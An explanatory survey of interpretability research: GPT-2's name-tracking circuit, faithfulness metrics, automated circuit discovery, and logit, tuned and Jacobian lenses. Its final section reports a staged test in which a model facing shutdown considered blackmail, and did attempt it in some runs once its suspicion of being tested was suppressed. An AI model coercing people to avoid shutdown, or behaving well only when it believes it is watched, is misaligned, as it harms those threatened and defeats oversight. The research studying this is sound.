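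The researchers then investigated why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The key at "Mary" can't contain information about which name comes up again later, so they used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers through their queries at the last token. They could target the queries alone because each head computes its queries separately from its keys and values. They found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which put about half of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

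An S-inhibition head could pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the outputs of all four heads with the outputs those heads gave on altered sentences. For example, swapping the two names in the first clause changes the position of the first "John" but not which name is repeated. The table shows the logit difference for each combination.

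| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The two effects roughly add up:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one. Similarly, $n$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the inverted one and 0 for a random one. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

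The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so some earlier head must have brought the information about the first "John" there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found four main heads. Their attention weights showed that two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. The induction heads rely on two previous-token heads through K-composition, as in repeated text. But in this task, the induction heads' output gives later heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the token that followed it.

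The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the heads have less distinct attention patterns and act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
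| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this information to the last token, so that name movers avoid "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

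### Heads that oppose the answer or replace other heads

The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as name movers do but write in the opposite direction, so they make the correct answer less likely. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that this might limit the loss when the model is wrong, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The researchers discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the negative heads' effect had weakened. From the heads that didn't already belong to another class, they selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal. Only four of these closely resemble name movers. One of the others normally tends to copy the first "John".

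The researchers suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this either.

### Testing the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested the circuit against three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the sentences with three names. They did the same for the circuit's 26 heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

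Faithfulness requires the circuit's logit difference, $F(C)$, to be close to the whole model's, $F(M)$. The circuit's was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the difference while using only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. But the 26 heads don't do the task alone. The MLP layers stayed intact throughout, and removing all but the first from the model lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

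Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a circuit contained the name movers but not the backup heads. It could be faithful, but removing the name movers would hurt it much more than the model. The researchers' circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes. When they searched for the worst sets, however, they found a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the sets that reveal this mix heads from several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

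Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be useful. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, also removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Tested this way, removing any head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value of 3.56, but the change for some backup heads was barely above 1%.

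The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

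### The same heads in another task

If every task used its own circuit, a complete explanation would require an endless list of circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) first repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads. One difference was that GPT-2 medium's single important negative head attended only to the second "John" and lowered that name's logit, which helped the model answer correctly.

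They then studied a task in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours, but it named the right one only 49.6% of the time. Across both tasks, path patching identified 32 heads as most important, and 25 of them (78%) were important in both. The main difference was that, in the colour task, the model used three heads that collect information from the question instead of the inhibition heads.

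The three inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes. This required knowing the correct answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the negative head directly lowers the logit of any colour it attends to. But changing only the inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5%. When all four heads were changed, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logit difference, as expected from the circuit for names.

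Circuits don't always overlap like this. Merullo and colleagues point out that GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of years with a later year shares almost no heads with its circuit for names.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% faithfulness score depends on several choices about how to run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with different choices. They replaced edges instead of whole heads. An edge is the part of a component's input that comes from one earlier component, and it exists because the stream is a sum. Replacing edges matches the proposed circuit more closely, since the circuit specifies connections as well as heads. With edges and specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above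 the wrong one than the whole model did.

Replacing heads at every position lowered the score, as did using values from one other sentence rather than an average over many. The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. In a made-up example, the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

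Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is calculated by dividing by the model's own logit difference, so it becomes extreme when that difference is close to zero. Barez and colleagues also describe this problem for a related measure. The variation was large even without the extreme cases, so the circuit matches the model's average much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

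Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing outputs with their averages over sentences with three names preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Replacing outputs with zeros removes this information, so a faithful circuit would also need the components that supply it. A score of 87% can therefore be interpreted only if the ablation method is known.

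### Several circuits for one behaviour

A behaviour can have more than one faithful circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that always gave the right output.

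Even a single circuit had many interpretations. For example, XOR can be expressed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation that matched its activity, and found an average of 536 valid assignments per circuit. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while training a network on several operations at once reduced the number. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

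These networks had no attention heads, and the test for circuits essentially measured only faithfulness. A completeness test would reject some circuits that leave out a parallel route. GPT-2 small still provides a milder example. *Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a circuit that left out the negative and backup heads, keeping only 13 of the 26 heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, and only the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was worse.

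Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. But a researcher who claims to have found the mechanism has to rule out the alternatives, and a high faithfulness score doesn't do that.

### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the circuit for names took a lot of manual work. Automated methods score every edge by its effect on the logit difference and keep the highest-scoring ones. Measuring each effect exactly requires a separate run per edge, which takes too long in large models, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients. A more accurate version uses integrated gradients, a method originally developed to score a model's inputs.

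Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these approaches on names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. They built circuits $C_k$ containing different shares $k$ of a model's edges and measured the faithfulness $f$ of each. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

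A score of 0 is best. The table gives the results for the task with names.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
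| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Selecting edges worked much better than selecting whole components, because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

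The good scores have limits. Small circuits are the easiest to understand, but those with under 1% of the edges hardly affect the measure, because it gives equal weight to all sizes up to the whole model. On the harder science questions, the best score for Llama was 0.18. In a small model built to contain a known circuit, the best method scored 0.81 at ranking the true edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

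*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients with a different attribution rule, which also worked well for edges in Llama 3.1. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applied attribution patching to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Anchoring has no obvious pair of right and wrong answers, so the study first checked that its measure tracked the effect.

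A list of important edges doesn't explain what the components do. AI agents might supply that explanation, but the circuit for names is too well known to be a fair test of them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main classes of heads, apparently from memory, and credited the work to Anthropic.

### From one circuit to other behaviours

The circuit for names shows that researchers can trace a language task through a trained transformer, from the logits back to the repeated word, and use the explanation to predict errors. GPT-2 medium has similar heads, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights.

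This result doesn't show that most behaviours have such compact explanations. The researchers picked a task with a short rule and a one-token answer, and GPT-2 small can do few of the tasks that matter in practice. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, it correctly answered 92% of the prompts with names, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and 3% of science questions. Finding the edges that matter in Llama is a start on harder tasks, but someone still has to work out what information those edges carry and which operations the MLP layers perform on it.

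## How well can intermediate states be read as words?

Someone who has found the important edges of a circuit still has to work out what information they carry. One way is to apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, which produces a ranked list of tokens.

### The logit lens

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called this method the logit lens. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it gives the probabilities

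$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_\ell)\big)$$

Applied after the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual predictions. Applied after an earlier layer, it gives the predictions the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 small, for example, the stream after layer 6 is the sum of 79 of the 157 vectors that make up the final stream, so the lens leaves out the other 78.

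nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2 XL, with its 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per position, while it predicted part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the lowest layers, the top token was often nonsense or a shallow guess, such as a word of the right part of speech. Better guesses followed, and the last layers refined them. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", one layer's guess would have made the word "autoreceptor", before the model settled on "autoregressive". The lens also showed changes of mind that didn't help. After "175", the model first favoured "million" and ended with a comma, but the correct word was "billion". In most cases, the token that the model finally chose was already near the top of the list by the middle layers.

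The states almost never looked like the input. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so the lens applied to a bare embedding returns roughly the input token. But the state after the first layer already resembled the final output more than the input, although nostalgebraist had expected the input token to fade gradually as the prediction took shape. Readers of the post suggested also measuring the distance from the input, which made the jump look smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

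In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma", and its second sentence repeated the phrase up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. This puzzled nostalgebraist, because the repetition was plain from the input. Induction heads, which researchers described a year later, are a likely explanation, since the word doesn't have to be present at the last position until a head copies it there. nostalgebraist's plots fit this account, because "plasma" stayed unusually readable at the position where it first occurred.

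The plain logit lens, which researchers still use, sometimes shows an answer in the middle of a model that differs from the one the model gives. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied it to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models read short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth," and had to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. In every model, the lens gave words for family relations a very high probability about two thirds of the way through. In almost all of them, this probability dipped again in the final layers. Accuracy dipped most in Phi-4-Reasoning. On stories with ten relations, the correct answer was its top token in up to 50% of cases at some intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the end, where it often printed a blank instead. Curth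 and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the chat format that the model was trained on.

### Why the layers share coordinates

The unembedding matrix is fitted only to the final state, but nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect sensible output when it is applied to earlier states. First, each layer adds to the stream, so a layer that adds little leaves the coordinates as they were. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which penalizes one large change more than several small ones. If a single layer makes a change with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1, but splitting the change equally across four layers reduces it to 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. A trained model will therefore tend to turn its input into a prediction gradually, in the same coordinates throughout.

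Neither reason guarantees that intermediate states can be read as words. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the first for "Paris" and the second for "Tokyo". The state (3, 1) then favours "Paris", but rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which the lens decodes as "Tokyo". The rotation loses no information, and if the later layers take it into account, the final output is the same. In a residual network, a layer could only rotate the state by adding the difference between the two vectors, (−4, 2), and using weights for this usually wouldn't reduce the training loss. The lens therefore relies on trained models tending to keep the same directions for the same words across layers, and this tendency is weaker in some models than in GPT-2.

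### The tuned lens

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models modeled on GPT-3. A variant that also ran the model's final layer helped only partly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, where the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

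The guesses can be biased even where they look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's output. If the lens showed an unbiased early version of the prediction, the two averages should agree. For GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

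There are two likely causes. The logit lens replaces everything that later layers add with zero, but their outputs may be far from zero on average. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, most sharply near the end. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

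The model itself stays frozen. Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the correct next word, so encoding facts that the model hasn't learned would not lower the lens's training loss. Training also takes little compute. For a model as wide as GPT-2 small, $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new unembedding matrix for that layer would have 38.6 million.

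In Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every depth, and on GPT-Neo it was much less biased. A lens trained on LLaMA worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. To test whether the lens relied on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens and removed them from the model's own states. These directions also tended to affect the model's output more than others did.

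Training a lens to predict the final answer creates a different problem, because it rewards the lens for outputting that answer as soon as it is predictable, even if the model is still computing something else. Suppose a question leads through "Mars" to the answer "red". At a layer where the stream represents "Mars", a lens that predicts the output well would already give "red". This shows how early the answer is predictable, but not how the model arrived at it.

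### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a lens that measures effects instead of learning to predict. They work at Anthropic and published it in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how the model's final states would change if an intermediate state changed slightly. The answer for one pair of positions is a square matrix of derivatives, where $L$ is the last layer:

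$$D_\ell^{\,t \to t'} = \frac{\partial h_L^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which entry $i$ of the final state at position $t'$ rises per unit of a tiny increase in entry $j$ at position $t$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over all positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The average, $J_\ell$, is one fixed matrix per layer, which anyone can then apply to a new text with a single multiplication:

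$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

A made-up example with two dimensions shows what the correction does. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Tokyo", and let the intermediate state be (1, 2). The logit lens scores "Paris" at 1 and "Tokyo" at 2, so it gives the wrong answer if the model goes on to say "Paris". Suppose that the later layers, on average, double the second entry and add the result to the first. Then

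$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the J-lens correctly puts "Paris" first. The 1s on the diagonal come from the stream's own passage past the later layers, and the 2 is what those layers contribute.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a state's general tendency to make the model output a certain word from effects specific to one prompt. The derivative in any single prompt mixes the two. In a question about the colour of a planet, for example, a little more "Mars" might make "red" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, few of which call for a colour, the remaining effect should mostly be on the word "Mars" itself. Averaging over later positions also lets the lens pick up concepts that may appear in the model's output several words later.

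In the Mars example, the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it produced fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six kinds of prompts with a known intermediate concept, including arithmetic, rhymes and words with typing errors. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both other lenses even when its average included only ten prompts. In most layers, however, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

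*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens in all 11 layers tested, whether the average covered 30 or 150 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues would also expect the J-lens to lose on one of the measures used, the rank of the correct answer. But it lost on a second task too, where the theory behind the method predicts it should win. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models in the original experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how their results depend on model size. Other researchers have since used the J-lens on open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the method doesn't fail on every model outside Anthropic.

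### Swapping a concept in mid-computation

A word on a list could be a side effect that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore changed the states and watched the answer. Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the stream along which the lens scores that token. To replace one concept with another, they put the two vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ side by side in a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the state contains, and exchanged the two amounts:

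$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, computes the state's two coordinates, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random one of the same category produced the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

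These results would be weaker evidence if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", because swapping it would then change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept began to work about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. If the first swap worked only because the concept's vector contained the answer, both swaps should begin to work at the same depth, so the model seems to find the animal first and then its number of legs.

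The researchers also tested whether one vector serves many purposes. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap produced the correct answer for China each time. They then tried months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. For numbers, this is either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because its representation of a number doesn't line up with the vector for the number's token.

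Swaps can also change a plan. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the second line with "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. After a swap replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme had influenced it.

Vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked less well than J-lens vectors for interventions that change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues see this as a real difference between the methods, and regard the first two lenses mainly as tools for decoding.

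### Where the readout is noise, and how much it covers

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Coherent concepts appear from about 38% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and readouts from the last 8% or so of layers mostly show the next token. Even in the layers between, some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read that content. One of their experiments, which didn't use the lens, suggests that the states do behave differently after those layers. They gave the model a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, and followed the state at that position. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as $\alpha$ rose. From about 38% of the way through the model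 onwards, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold value of $\alpha$.

Later work attributes at least part of the problem to the lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured its approximation errors in Qwen3-8B and found them largest in the layers farthest from the output. A single averaged matrix becomes a worse approximation as the number of layers it has to cover grows. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant, the R-lens, that changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. It gives clearer words in early layers and sometimes finds relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

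The readable part of the stream is also small. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce any state, and a good fit alone would prove nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few vectors at a time, with positive weights, and counted how many improved the fit more than random directions did. In the layers with coherent readouts, the typical number was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

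A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this vector into a readable part, which a few J-lens vectors could express, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

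The readout therefore has no words for most of what a state contains. Many of the features that lie mainly outside the readable part concern grammar and low-level bookkeeping. The model needs these features to write a fluent sentence, though most users find them less interesting than the model's unstated conclusions.

### Names of a single token

Every lens described so far can only show single tokens. If Sonnet 4.5 recognises a prompt injection (an attempt to slip instructions to a model inside other text), the J-lens may show "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, and the reader has to put them together. "Blackmail" shows up as "black". A model that splits numbers into digits has no token for twenty-two, even if it has a direction for that number. The readout also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

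Gurnee and colleagues used a template lens to try to read whole words, not only the single tokens in the vocabulary. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the model's states at the end of those passages and corrected for what all the words have in common. This gave one vector for each word, however many tokens it has. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed its answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. But the vectors come from contexts in which the model is about to output the word, and like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step. Researchers also have to choose the words in advance.

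Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list. In one of their examples, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Before it can answer "event horizon", it has to think of a black hole, but in Llama-3.1-8B the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Their method, Concept Lens, has two steps:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first tokens, gives each to the model along with the original prompt, and lets the model complete the concept. From "black" it might get "black hole".
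2. It asks the model to remember each candidate while reading an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. It derives a vector for the candidate from the model's states during that sentence, and compares it with the original state.

Across 2,400 prompts and five models, this method put the right concept among the top ten entries for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. The template lens reached 21.7%. Most failures occurred in the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The candidates come from the prompt as well as the state, so the second step has to filter out concepts that merely suit the text. That step does depend on the whole phrase. When the researchers split ordinary words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and compared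 the derived vector with the J-lens vectors of 500 words, the original word was the best match in at least 98% of cases.

Concept Lens can also show a difference that isn't visible in a model's answers. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in two logic puzzles, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. The readout included "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other, although nothing in the answer indicated a contradiction.

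### What an average hides

The matrix $J_\ell$ is the same for every text, but the later layers respond differently to different texts. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the factor of 2 is the average of 5 in one kind of text and −1 in another. The state (1, 2) then leads to (11, 2) in the first kind, so the model outputs "Paris", and to (−1, 2) in the second, so it outputs "Tokyo". The J-lens gives "Paris" in both cases because it describes a state's average effect, which may differ from its effect in the text at hand.

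Yan and colleagues worked out what such an average means mathematically. Let $f$ be the function that turns an intermediate state $h$ into the average of the final states at this and later positions. If the states follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\, h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

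The right-hand side is the slope of the line that ordinary linear regression would fit. For example, if $f(x) = x^3$ and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3x^2] = 3$, and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3$. If $x$ is instead close to 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1.

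If states were normally distributed, averaging derivatives and fitting a regression to the same future states would give the same matrix, so the contrast between a lens based on effects and one based on correlations is less clear-cut than it seems. The J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens must then come from other differences. Real states are not normally distributed, the tuned lens adds a constant vector, and it is fitted only to the next token's probabilities, whereas the J-lens also averages over later positions. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the constant accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's better predictions, so the tuned lens hardly uses the state at those depths.

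The average also gives some positions much more influence than others. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the derivative for every pair of an earlier and a later position, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one nearby. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Building the matrix from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives helped it recover the right intermediate concepts. This selection reduces the noise in the average but still produces one matrix for all texts.

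### Present in the readout or used by the model

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a word can appear in the readout without the model using it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language, asked different questions about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the states at the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
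| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | "Peseta" | "Franc" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, with a French sentence inserted | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Across eight passages, the name of a language, such as "Spanish", appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. But the model relied on that word only in tasks that asked for the language or for something it had to infer from the language. To continue the text, the model evidently used other information about the language.

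A model can also keep count without number words appearing in the readout, so their absence isn't evidence that it isn't counting. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. While it did this, the readout contained almost no number words. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

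The tuned lens has a similar limitation. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and tracked the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" through the layers. From those scores alone, a simple classifier could recover much about the picture that the question had not asked for, such as the sphere's material. The researchers point out that although this shows the information is available, it does not establish that the model bases its answer on it.

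The distinction matters most when people use a lens to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". With no intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

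This is evidence that suspicion of a test contributed to the good behaviour, but the intervention is harder to interpret than swapping "spider" for "ant". Because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, removing it also makes the model less likely to write that word. A model that can't write "this is a test" in its reasoning may reason differently as a result, so the experiment doesn't show whether the silent thought or the written one affected the behaviour.

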